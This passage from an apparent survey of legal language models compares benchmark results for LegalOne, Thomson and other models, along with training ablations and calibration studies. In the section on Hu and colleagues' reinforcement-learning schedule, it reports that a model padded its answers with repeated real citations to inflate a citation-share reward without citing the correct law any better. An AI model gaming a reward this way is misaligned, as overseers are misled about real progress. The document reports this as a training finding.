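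Fei and colleagues suggested that developers start from stronger models such as Qwen. LegalOne is built on such a model, and Li and colleagues compare it with the official Qwen3 models of the same size. Qwen's developers had already trained those models to answer questions, so this comparison removes much of the advantage that legal models had over raw models in 2023. The table shows average LexEval scores for the official model and for LegalOne.

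| Level | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 29.7 → 51.0 (+21.3) | 44.3 → 58.6 (+14.3) | 49.6 → 62.7 (+13.1) |
| Understanding | 64.3 → 82.6 (+18.3) | 78.5 → 86.6 (+8.1) | 79.3 → 87.8 (+8.5) |
| Logical inference | 54.9 → 65.6 (+10.7) | 54.7 → 72.6 (+17.9) | 60.2 → 74.7 (+14.5) |
| All 23 tasks | 49.5 → 60.6 (+11.0) | 56.7 → 67.6 (+10.9) | 60.1 → 71.2 (+11.1) |

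The overall gain was about 11 points at every size, but the skill that improved most depended on the size of the model. The smallest model gained most in memorisation, largely because its score on legal rules rose from 49.1% to 96.0%. The larger official models already got most of those rules right, so they had less room to improve in memorisation. Their biggest gains were in inference.

The results for single tasks give a better idea of what the 8-billion-parameter model learnt:

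| Level | Task | Qwen3-8B (%) | LegalOne-8B (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Concepts | 40.4 | 60.0 | +19.6 |
| Memorisation | Rules | 87.8 | 99.7 | +11.9 |
| Memorisation | Legal change | 20.7 | 28.3 | +7.7 |
| Understanding | Elements | 86.8 | 91.6 | +4.8 |
| Understanding | Fact verification | 46.3 | 55.7 | +9.3 |
| Understanding | Reading comprehension | 94.0 | 95.0 | +1.0 |
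| Understanding | Relations | 73.2 | 97.6 | +24.4 |
| Understanding | Entities | 96.2 | 99.0 | +2.8 |
| Logical inference | Charge | 80.7 | 80.1 | −0.6 |
| Logical inference | Article | 91.0 | 98.0 | +7.0 |
| Logical inference | Penalty | 34.2 | 57.6 | +23.4 |
| Logical inference | Multi-hop reasoning | 30.2 | 59.4 | +29.2 |
| Logical inference | Calculation | 78.3 | 89.3 | +11.0 |
| Logical inference | Argument mining | 46.6 | 63.6 | +17.0 |

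More than half of LegalOne's gain in understanding comes from one task, labelling the relation between two people or things in a text. GPT-4 scored almost exactly as high as LegalOne on this task when its prompt included worked examples, so LegalOne may have learnt mainly how the labels work. Fact verification is a better test of understanding because examples barely helped GPT-4 with it. LegalOne gained nine points on fact verification but still got 44% of the questions wrong.

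The most impressive gain in the table is in multi-hop reasoning, where LegalOne-8B answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain may come from recall, because the questions also depend on doctrine and LegalOne did far better on legal concepts. LegalOne scored 11 points higher than Qwen3-8B on calculation, which depends less on doctrine.

The older exam dataset JEC-QA shows much the same pattern. LegalOne-8B's score rose from 48.4% to 63.2% on knowledge questions and from 40.8% to 61.5% on case questions. The larger gain on case questions suggests that the model learnt more than facts, although good recall of the law would help with those questions too.

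### Which stage of training helped?

To find out where the gains came from, Li and colleagues tested versions of LegalOne with some of the training stages left out. All of these versions started from the raw Qwen3 models. These are their LexEval averages:

| Version | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Qwen3 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 44.8 | 59.7 | 63.7 |
| Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 57.1 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
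| Mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 67.6 | 71.2 |

With fine-tuning alone, the two larger models beat their official versions, but the smallest scored nearly five points below its own. Li and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the legal knowledge to handle complex instructions. They don't give the raw model's score, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning harmed it. Qwen's own training may simply have suited a model of that size better.

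Mid-training added 12.3 points to the smallest model, 6.4 to the middle one and 4.6 to the largest. Comparing the versions with and without mid-training is the most informative comparison in the study, because both use the same raw model and fine-tuning examples. A small model probably gains more because it has stored less law from its general training.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of legal text, because mid-training also included general text and the mid-trained version had much more training overall. Li and colleagues also put all the fine-tuning examples into the last part of mid-training, which gave that version extra training on them.

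Reinforcement learning added 3.5, 1.5 and 2.9 points on LexEval, from the smallest model to the largest, and 1.5, 1.9 and 6.0 points on JEC-QA. Li and colleagues write that larger models gain more at this stage and suggest that this may reflect a scaling law. The JEC-QA gains fit that claim, but on LexEval the smallest model gained the most. Three model sizes and two conflicting benchmarks are too little evidence for a scaling law.

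### German and English-language law

Bashir and colleagues avoided the problem of raw base models by starting from the official chat versions of two general models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They tested each before and after fine-tuning on questions about German statutes.

They also compared two sets of training questions. For the "standard" set, a single prompt told GPT-4 to turn each passage into questions and answers. The "graded" set is the filtered one with four levels of difficulty. Section 857 of the German Civil Code, for example, provides that possession passes to the heir. The standard question about it asks which provision governs the inheritance of possession. One graded question describes a tenant who dies and an acquaintance who takes valuables from the locked flat before the heir arrives, then asks whether the heir already possesses them.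 (Yes.)

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two kinds of test about the Civil Code and two about legal documents from the web.

| Model and training questions | Civil Code, open | Civil Code, multiple choice | Web documents, open | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, none | 39.2 | 64.0 | 43.0 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA, standard | 37.6 | 64.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA, graded | 59.2 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
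| Gemma, none | 36.8 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, standard | 46.6 | 67.1 | 41.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemma, graded | 76.4 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 71.2 |

Training on the graded questions raised scores on every test. Training on the standard ones made little difference to the multiple-choice scores and lowered LLaMA's scores on open questions, even though these questions also came from legal texts. Training on legal content is evidently not enough by itself. The experiment can't show whether the range of difficulty or the removal of poor questions mattered more, because the standard set had neither.

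Gemma's gain of nearly 40 points on open questions about the Civil Code is hard to interpret. Bashir and colleagues kept every section used in the tests out of the training data, so fine-tuning could not have taught Gemma those provisions directly. It may have helped Gemma use knowledge it already had. It may also have trained Gemma to write short answers that cite a section, which the grader, GPT-4.1, may have scored higher. Gemma gained 8.1 points on multiple-choice questions about the same code, and this is a safer estimate of how much better it became at answering questions about German law because style can't affect the score.

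SaulLM is the best-known legal model for English-language law. Its developers used a legal corpus of more than 30 billion tokens for continued pretraining. Li and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed general models on legal benchmarks. That lead is weak evidence that the legal training helped unless the general models include SaulLM's own base with comparable chat training. FLawN-T5's developers instead fine-tuned T5, an older general model, on legal instructions. Comparing SaulLM with FLawN-T5 would have the same problem as the LaWGPT comparison, since the two differ in both their starting models and their training.

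### What else could explain LegalOne's gains?

LegalOne's lead over the official Qwen3 models is too large and consistent to be luck. It is harder to show that legal content caused the lead, because the two sets of models also differ in several other ways.

Chat training had to prepare the official models for requests of every kind, while LegalOne's developers could concentrate on legal ones. Some of the official models' scores seem to reflect failures to answer properly. Qwen3-4B scored 15.4% on predicting penalties, less than the 20% expected from picking one of the five options at random, while LegalOne-4B scored 60.8%. Without that task, LegalOne-4B's gain in inference falls from 17.9 points to 12.4, which is still substantial.

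A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote part of LegalOne's mid-training text. A small model that imitates a much stronger one may become better at reasoning in any subject. Imitation can't fully explain LegalOne's gains, because LegalOne-8B scored slightly higher than the larger model at all three levels (62.7 against 58.3 in memorisation, for example). But the larger model drew on legal scholarship when it wrote the text, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of its legal sources.

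Practice on similar tasks may explain some of LegalOne's gains on LexEval, but it doesn't explain all the results. Several of LegalOne's reinforcement learning tasks closely resemble LexEval tasks, including penalty prediction, where the gains are among the largest. However, charge prediction hardly improved at any model size, although the training included judgments. Argument mining improved by 17 points at the largest size without a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, though the fine-tuning data may have included examples closer to it.

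LegalOne and LexEval share a first author, and a team can gain an advantage on its own benchmark, even if no test questions leak, by choosing training tasks that it knows will raise the score. But LegalOne-8B's average gain was even larger on JEC-QA, which a different team built, at 17.8 points, so the shared authorship probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. Contamination could have affected the JEC-QA scores too.

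Bias in grading LexEval's writing tasks can't explain the gains, because LegalOne-8B's lead over Qwen3-8B grows slightly, from 11.1 points to 11.7, when those tasks are excluded.

### Experiments that would isolate legal content

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same raw model, one on law and the other on a different subject. Medicine would be a good choice because it also has textbooks, guidelines and individual cases that call for careful reasoning. Both copies would be trained with the same number of tokens, teacher, question types and reinforcement learning method. If the medical copy improved on legal inference nearly as much as the legal one, most of the legal copy's gain would come from practice in reasoning and answering.

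Developers could measure memorisation more cheaply by training a model on a randomly chosen half of a country's statutes and testing it on both halves. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 40% to 65% on the statutes in the training text and from 40% to 50% on the rest. The 10-point gain on both halves would come from better answering habits and general legal knowledge, and the extra 15 points on the training half would come from the content of those particular statutes. The random choice matters because a base model is likely to know famous statutes better than obscure ones.

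Bashir and colleagues have already run half of this experiment by testing their models on sections left out of the training data. Testing the same models on sections from the training data would show how much German law they had memorised. The ModernBERT results provide a rougher comparison of the same kind, because the training text contained American terms but mostly lacked European ones.

A model that remembers more law will also answer more case questions correctly, so a test of inference needs an additional control for memory. The tester could put the relevant rule, or an invented one, in every prompt and then compare the legal model with its base. LegalOne's developers have released its parameters, so anyone with a modest computer could run this test on the 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B. If LegalOne's lead on multi-hop questions disappeared once both models had the rule, that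 lead would have come from knowing the law rather than from reasoning with it.

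## Legal models against the strongest general models

LegalOne-8B beat the official Qwen3 model of its size by 11 points on LexEval, but a court or law firm can also choose a far larger general model. Until about 2025, the large general model was clearly the better choice. The best legal models of 2026 match or beat leading general models on some tests, mostly ones that resemble their training tasks, and lose to them on others.

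### The early gap

In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 52.35 on LawBench, while the best legal model, Fuzi-Mingcha, averaged 33.05 despite its suspiciously high reading score. The gap on LexEval in 2024 was about the same, with 52.4 for GPT-4 and 30.2 for the best legal model. The LawBench and LexEval papers both blame weak base models. Most legal models had started from early models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, some of which followed instructions poorly. Small size can't fully explain the gap, because the general model Qwen-14B-Chat scored 48.6 on LexEval with 14 billion parameters.

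Those early legal models have fallen behind general models. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on ChJGBench, where a model writes the reasoning and ruling of a Chinese court judgment. On a scale from 0 to 1, Wisdom-Interrogatory averaged 0.373 and DISC-LawLLM-7B averaged 0.448, while Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, averaged 0.641. Li and colleagues left existing legal models out of their tests of LegalOne because those models were so far behind.

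### LegalOne on LexEval

LegalOne-8B has 8 billion parameters and Kimi-K2-thinking about a trillion, yet their LexEval scores are close:

| Level | LegalOne-8B | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 62.7 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| Understanding | 87.8 | 85.7 | 88.8 |
| Logical inference | 74.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Discrimination | 41.6 | 41.1 | 42.9 |
| Generation | 69.0 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
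| Ethics | 67.8 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| All 23 tasks | 71.2 | 71.8 | 72.8 |

Kimi led LegalOne at every level, but never by more than 3.5 points. GPT-5 scored higher than LegalOne overall only because it was better at writing and ethics. Over the 14 tasks that test memorisation, understanding and inference, LegalOne averaged 76.8, GPT-5 75.5 and Kimi 78.1.

LegalOne's lead over GPT-5 in inference comes entirely from one task, charge prediction, which is a weak test of legal reasoning. Without it, GPT-5 would lead 74.0 to 73.6.

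The memorisation result suggests that a model with just 8 billion parameters can store as much of the tested law as GPT-5. But LexEval's rules task covers only two well-known codes, so the result may not extend to obscure statutes like those in CLaw.

On the older exam questions in JEC-QA, LegalOne scored 61.5% on case questions, the highest in the comparison, although Kimi's 61.2% is practically the same. On knowledge questions, LegalOne scored 63.2%, behind Kimi at 69.5% and DeepSeek-R1 at 67.9%. GPT-5 trailed LegalOne on both, with 60.9% on knowledge and 57.8% on cases.

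LegalOne was trained on tasks much like LexEval's, while the general models had to work out what each question required. The tests also limited the context to 16,000 tokens, which might cut off a model that reasons at length. The results still have some value, but a test by another team is more informative.

### Writing a court judgment

*ChJGBench* tests models on 3,462 judgments from 2019 to 2024, of which 1,650 are civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative (disputes with public authorities). A model receives the background of a case and the facts the court found, then writes the court's reasoning and decision. Another model, Qwen3-Plus, extracts the charges, articles of law, amounts and other elements from the answer, and fixed formulas turn them into scores. For the disputed issues, the justification and some of the rulings, Qwen3-Plus also labels how well each point matches the real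 judgment.

The scoring is stricter than LawBench's. For a fine, a prison term or a payment, the error is divided by the larger of the predicted and actual values, and the result is subtracted from 1. If the court imposed 12 months and the model predicts 24, it scores 0.5, compared with about 0.88 under LawBench's logarithmic scoring.

| Model | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
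| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.701 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.776 | 0.658 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.642 |
| Grok-4 | 0.752 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.772 | 0.634 | 0.624 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.525 |
| LegalOne (legal) | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.572 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (legal) | 0.367 | 0.395 | 0.334 |

LegalOne tied for second in criminal cases but came sixth in civil cases and seventh in administrative ones. Its criminal result is strong evidence that a small legal model can compete on a task its developers did not design. LegalOne also cited criminal provisions better than every general model except Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 of 0.718 against Gemini's 0.746.

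In civil cases, LegalOne scored 0.786 on predicting whether the court upheld the plaintiff's claims, behind only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Its justifications were much weaker, scoring 0.590 against 0.722 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test of outcomes alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to a judge or lawyer who has to rely on the reasons.

Criminal cases may suit a small model because most of the relevant law is in one code and the judgments follow a fairly standard pattern. Some of the civil judgments apply laws that have since been repealed, because the Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, torts and marriage on 1 January 2021. LegalOne's developers prioritised provisions still in force, which could have lowered its scores on civil cases. This doesn't explain its low score in administrative cases, where it got 0.574 on predicting orders such as the annulment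 of an official decision, while Grok-4 got 0.796.

LegalOne's training data may include some of these judgments, because its legal text comes from a period that overlaps with the one the test covers. If so, its weak administrative results are even stronger evidence that it handles administrative cases poorly.

### Training a model for the task itself

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write judgments. (Hu is also the first author of the ChJGBench paper.) They took questions and answers from 2.73 million court documents and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning that connects them. They kept an example only if the model they were training could reach the right answer after reading that reasoning.

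The method has two unusual features, the first of which is that fine-tuning gives equal weight to the reasoning and the answer in these examples. Hu and colleagues did this by averaging the error over each part separately. The reasoning averages 3,922 tokens and the answer 902, so ordinary fine-tuning would give about 81% of the weight to the reasoning, although the answer contains the actual ruling.

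The second is a schedule for reinforcement learning. The main reward, for correct results, is always on, while six extra rewards, for things such as citing real statutes, are used one at a time. When an extra reward stops improving results on a separate set of development questions, the program switches it off and returns to the best version of the model from that period.

An experiment shows why the schedule is useful. One extra reward is the share of the model's citations that refer to real provisions. An answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, but it would score 0.9 if it gave the real citation nine times. When the researchers left this reward on throughout training, the model learnt to do something similar. Its citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5 and the reward rose from 0.54 to 0.93, but its score for citing the correct law rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. With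 the schedule, the model made 4.3 citations per answer and scored 0.681 for citing the correct law.

The finished model averaged 0.779 on ChJGBench, compared with 0.747 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.729 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was better than Gemini at citing the law (0.689 to 0.644) and justifying decisions, but Gemini was better at predicting fines, prison terms and civil payments.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on court documents, which alone raised Qwen3-8B's average from 0.641 to 0.740, almost level with Gemini. The two new techniques together added another 0.039. Training on the task itself seems to have been decisive, because LegalOne, another 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family, did much worse at citing law. Weighting LegalOne's ChJGBench results by the number of cases of each type gives about 0.50, although the two papers' results come from separate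 tests.

Hu and colleagues kept the test cases out of their model's training data, so simple leakage doesn't explain its result. But the model was trained on millions of examples in the style of the test, and the general models were not. This suggests that a small model with enough such training can beat a leading general model at writing Chinese judgments, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at legal work overall.

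Results on other benchmarks support this narrower reading. On LawBench, the trained model had the highest score for predicting charges but not for predicting articles or sentences. It came first on one of three tasks from LegalBench, the American benchmark, with 96.4% against 94.6% for GPT-5.1. Every score on that task is a multiple of 1/55, so the lead is apparently one question. On questions about judicial ethics in New York, the trained model scored 68.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 83.6%.

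LaborLawLLM specialises in an even narrower field, Chinese labour law. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* reports that it clearly outperformed both general models and older legal models on twelve kinds of task, including reciting provisions and calculating compensation. The same team designed the training data and the benchmark around these tasks, so the result has the same limitation. Some questions also use disputes that a language model invented to fit a particular provision, which makes the right provision easier to identify than in a real dispute.

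### Judging other models' answers

Knowing the law should also help a model recognise a good legal answer. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The model had to pick the better answer in each pair, and people had checked which one that was. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of question | LegalOne-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
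|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 83.5 | 76.5 | 91.8 |
| Understanding | 65.8 | 68.9 | 81.4 |
| Analysis | 80.1 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Decision | 73.8 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| Writing | 54.8 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| All pairs | 74.7 | 75.7 | 86.9 |

LegalOne was seven points better than Qwen3-8B at judging answers to knowledge questions, which fits the evidence that it remembers more law. But it was hardly better than chance at judging legal documents, and nearly 16 points worse than Qwen3-8B, which is a large gap even with only 124 pairs of documents. The source texts are long, so LegalOne may have struggled to compare two full drafts. Huang and colleagues conclude that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal answers are not necessarily related abilities.

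Developers who need a model to grade legal answers during training would do better with a strong general model than with a legal model, at least in these tests. Giving the model a reference answer, if they have one, would also help, since references raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%.

### Thomson

The legal models above are small. The best test of whether specialisation can still help the strongest models comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw and the news agency Reuters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, for work in law, tax and journalism.

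The team started from the finished chat model rather than the raw one and changed all of its parameters. They first adjusted the model's values to fit a publicly written set of principles, which produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. They then continued pretraining, trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which included research tasks with search tools.

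Chen and colleagues estimate that the computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. Much of that paid for methods and software that the company can reuse, but a firm starting from nothing is unlikely to get a similar model for $450,000.

The table gives the scores on ten groups of legal tests, as percentages.

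| Legal tests | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Finding legal sources | 49.0 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| Classification | 68.7 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| Questions about supplied documents | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 78.2 |
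| Summaries | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Contracts | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 75.9 |
| Questions written by lawyers | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Long research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 80.6 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 55.5 |
| Average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 75.6 |

Thomson scored higher than its base model in every group and finished level with Claude Opus 4.8. The general model GLM-5.2 was close behind with 78.1, followed by GPT-5.4 with 76.5 and Kimi K3 with 76.1.

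The order of the top models depends heavily on single groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro would lead Thomson by 77.8 to 77.6 without the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests work that takes many steps and on which Gemini did very badly. Kimi K3 would come first without the questions written by lawyers, on which it scored 61.4 and every other model scored at least 84. The table supports the claim that Thomson is among the leading models, but not that it is the best.

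Legal training need not explain all of Thomson's gains. Snowdon, which received only the adjustment to its values, scored 82.8 on LegalBench, four points above the base model and slightly above Thomson. The adjustment also accounts for all of Thomson's gain on contracts and 4.3 of the 6.7 points it gained in reasoning. The adjustment may have changed how readily the model answered directly, but the scores alone can't show the reason.

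The later stages helped with longer work. Scores rose from Snowdon to Thomson by 29 points on the Harvey benchmark, 10.5 on research reports and 8.5 on questions about supplied documents. Part of this gain made up for an earlier loss, since Snowdon had fallen well below the base model on all three. The later stages also taught the model to use tools and to work in tax and journalism, so even these gains can't be attributed to legal text alone.

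In its research reports, Thomson covered more of the required points than its base model did (0.87 against 0.82), but the cited sources supported a slightly smaller share of its claims (0.83 against 0.85). There were only 53 legal research questions, so neither difference is certain.

### Exams and contracts

Thomson compares worst with its rivals on the tests most like a law exam. On multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, it scored 90.8%, above its base model's 86.8% but below Opus 4.8's 94.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.9%. On LEXam, a collection of law-school exam questions, it scored 82.9%, slightly below its base model and 11 points below Opus. General models are evidently very good at these exams without special training.

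Chen and colleagues list seven open legal benchmarks, including these two, and describe Thomson's results on them as comparable to those of an Opus-level model. Thomson averages 69.6 on the seven, well above its base model's 63.2 but below Opus 4.8's 72.5. Thomson therefore catches up in the overall legal average partly through tests that Thomson Reuters wrote, such as the lawyers' questions. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, and they may reflect the firm's work better than an exam. But a company that both writes the tests and trains the model can unintentionally favour its own idea of a good answer.

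Thomson is also weak on contracts. The contract tests include finding clauses in commercial agreements, reading merger agreements and deciding whether an insurance policy covers a claim. Thomson scored 71.0, seventh of the ten models, while Kimi K3 led with 77.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 74.9. On ContractScrub, Thomson Reuters' own contract benchmark, Thomson's score rose from 40.9% to 56.3%, but Snowdon had already reached 55.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%. A firm that mainly reviews contracts would have little reason to choose Thomson on these results.

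### A preference study with unequal tools

Lawyers preferred Thomson's answers by a wide margin in a separate study, but that study compared complete systems, including their search tools. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news. Its five rivals (GPT-5.5, two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) could search the web.

The 35 evaluators, all attorney editors, wrote their own questions and compared two answers without knowing which system had produced which. They covered 2,009 legal tasks and 1,026 general ones. On the legal tasks, they preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%.

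Evaluators rated Thomson's answers 5 to 10 points higher for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness, on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for legal soundness were about the same, differing by between −1.2 and +2.4 points. Access to a good legal database could produce this pattern, since it lets a model add relevant authorities to an answer that was already broadly right.

Chen and colleagues also compared the full Thomson system with a version that could search only the news. Lawyers preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the news-only version on 24%. That margin is about as large as Thomson's lead over its rivals, so the removed components could account for much of the lead. But different pairs of systems can produce similar percentages for different reasons, so the similarity doesn't prove this.

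The research reports test the model itself better, because every model used the same tools. Opus 4.8 scored 90.8, Kimi K3 89.8, GLM-5.2 89.0 and Thomson 88.9. Repeating the preference study with the licensed databases connected to Opus and to Thomson's base model would show how much the training added. The original study is still informative for customers, because Thomson Reuters can offer its databases and a rival may not have access to them. But the company could have connected the same databases to a general model.

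### How long a lead lasts

General models have overtaken one generation of legal models. Qwen3-8B, which has no specialised legal training, scored 60.1 on LexEval in the 2026 run, twice the score of the best legal model of 2024. More generous grading of the writing tasks explains some of the difference, but not most of it. By 2026, a developer with an early legal model would have gained more by replacing it than by improving it.

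Thomson is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-397B, which Chen and colleagues describe as broadly comparable to the leading models of November 2025. Thomson surpassed several models from February to June 2026 on many tasks, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the extra training was worth up to seven months of general progress. If general models keep improving at about that rate, a legal model that isn't retrained would lose its advantage over new ones within a year. Developing Thomson took three months, which is a good part of that time.

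Its developers can repeat the process on a newer base, and they expect later rounds to be faster. Whether the gain will stay as large is uncertain. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same training raised the average score of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 0.31 and that of Qwen3-8B by 0.14, which would make sense if a better base has less to learn. LegalOne, however, gained about 11 points over the official models at all three sizes. Thomson Reuters also trained a smaller model from Qwen3.6-35B, whose legal average rose by 2.5 points, half the large model's gain.

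Users of general models can also get some of the improvement without any training. Chen and colleagues had models write three answers to each question and then combine them into one. Across four groups of tests, this raised Thomson's base by 6.1 points to 71.2, almost the same as the 71.9 Thomson scored with a single answer. Combining answers improved Thomson too, but only by 2.0 points. The method takes about four times as much computing per question, so training is cheaper for a company that answers very many questions.

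A court may not be able to use the best general model, either because it won't send confidential files to an outside company or because it can't pay for a very large model. It should then compare a legal model with the best general models it can run itself. On Thomson Reuters' tests, the smaller Thomson had a legal average of 75.2, against 72.7 for its base model and 70.5 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model that a court could not run on its own computers, scored about the same as Thomson, at 75.3.

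## What legal specialisation costs a model

Legal training can make a model better at law but worse in other ways. The model may answer questions even when the law it needs is missing, get worse at subjects such as mathematics, or follow instructions less reliably. Researchers have found signs of all three problems, though the legal text itself is not always the most likely cause.

### Answering with half the law

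*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect that part of the law is missing. Its benchmark, SearchFireSafety, covers South Korean fire-safety law, in which an act sets out general principles and leaves the details to decrees, rules and technical standards. An answer therefore often depends on two provisions, one of which refers to the other.

GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions. Filtering removed 1,076 questions that were answerable from the first provision alone, 58 that were unanswerable even with both, and those that were badly formed, which left 3,395. Each model answered these with no legal text, with both provisions ("full context") and with only the first ("partial context"). In partial context, the right answer is always that the question cannot be answered, and the prompt includes an instruction to choose that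 option if the supplied text does not contain the answer.

One question is how to measure a floor's area when deciding whether it is "windowless" and so needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. A floor counts as windowless if its usable openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area. The fire-safety decree refers to a building decree, whose rule is to measure from the centrelines of the walls. The centreline option is therefore correct when the prompt includes both decrees, but "cannot be answered" is correct when it includes only the fire-safety decree.

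The definition of floor area can change the result. Suppose a floor has 31 m² of openings and measures 900 m² from the centrelines of the walls but 960 m² from the outside. The threshold for openings is 30 m² by the first measure and 32 m² by the second, so measuring from the outside would wrongly class the floor as windowless.

These are the scores before any legal training, as percentages of correct answers:

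| Model | No text | Partial context | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 51.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 54.4 | 86.1 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1 | 43.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 72.1 | 85.2 |

Both Qwen models gave an unsupported answer to nearly half of the partial-context questions even before Chae and colleagues continued the models' pretraining on legal text. Afterwards, accuracy at both sizes rose with no text and with full context, but fell markedly with partial context. The researchers conclude that the training made the models more fluent in the field and more likely to commit to an answer, but less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

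Better recall could cause this. A model that has learnt the building decree may choose the centreline option even though the prompt doesn't contain the rule. The benchmark counts that as an error, as it would an invented definition, so some of the models' new errors may be correct statements of the law. Such answers are still risky, because a user can't check them against the supplied text and the model's memory may be out of date. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues note that models trained on older text often give obsolete standards.

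Alternatively, the models may have become less willing to choose "cannot be answered". Before the training, Qwen3-32B chose it for 13% of the questions with no text and 4% with full context, and earned no points. If it had guessed instead, it would have gained a few points in both conditions and lost many in partial context, without learning any law. Comparing how often the models abstained before and after training would show how much of their improvement came from abstaining less.

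Ordinary chat training can also make a model overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that general models fine-tuned to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, regardless of the chat format. A legal chat model might therefore look overconfident compared with its base model for reasons unrelated to law.

### Training a model to abstain

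Legal training doesn't have to make a model less cautious. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, adapted CaseHOLD, the American test in which a model picks the holding that fits a passage from a judgment. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions of this kind, with the correct answers, had these effects:

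| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.6% | 74.9% |
| Picked a holding when none was right | 21.8% | 38.1% |
| Chose "none" when a holding was right | 58.1% | 7.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.504 | 0.023 |

As in the Korean result, the trained model in the second row more often picked a holding when it should have abstained. But it also became much better at telling when "none" was the right answer. The original model chose "none" for 78% of the questions where that was right and 58% of those where it was wrong. After training, the figures were 62% and 7%.

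Training also cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right, from about 0.5 to 0.023. A model with an error of 0.5 might be 90% sure of its answers but right only 40% of the time. After training, the model's confidence was accurate enough that a law firm could reasonably have it flag every answer below a chosen level of confidence.

The right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Demir points out that a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while a lawyer loses only the time to look something up when a model abstains unnecessarily. Suppose a wrong answer is five times as bad as an unnecessary abstention, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. The expected loss is 5 × (1 − *p*) from answering and roughly *p* from abstaining, so the model should answer only if *p* is above 5/6, or 83%. A benchmark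 that scores only accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so guessing raises the expected score even when the model has only a 10% chance of being right.

The trained model's 38.1% is still a high rate of wrong citations, but Demir also tested six general chat models without the special training, and five of them did worse. GPT-4o-mini reached 85.6%. The sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did about as well as the trained model, at 37.8%.

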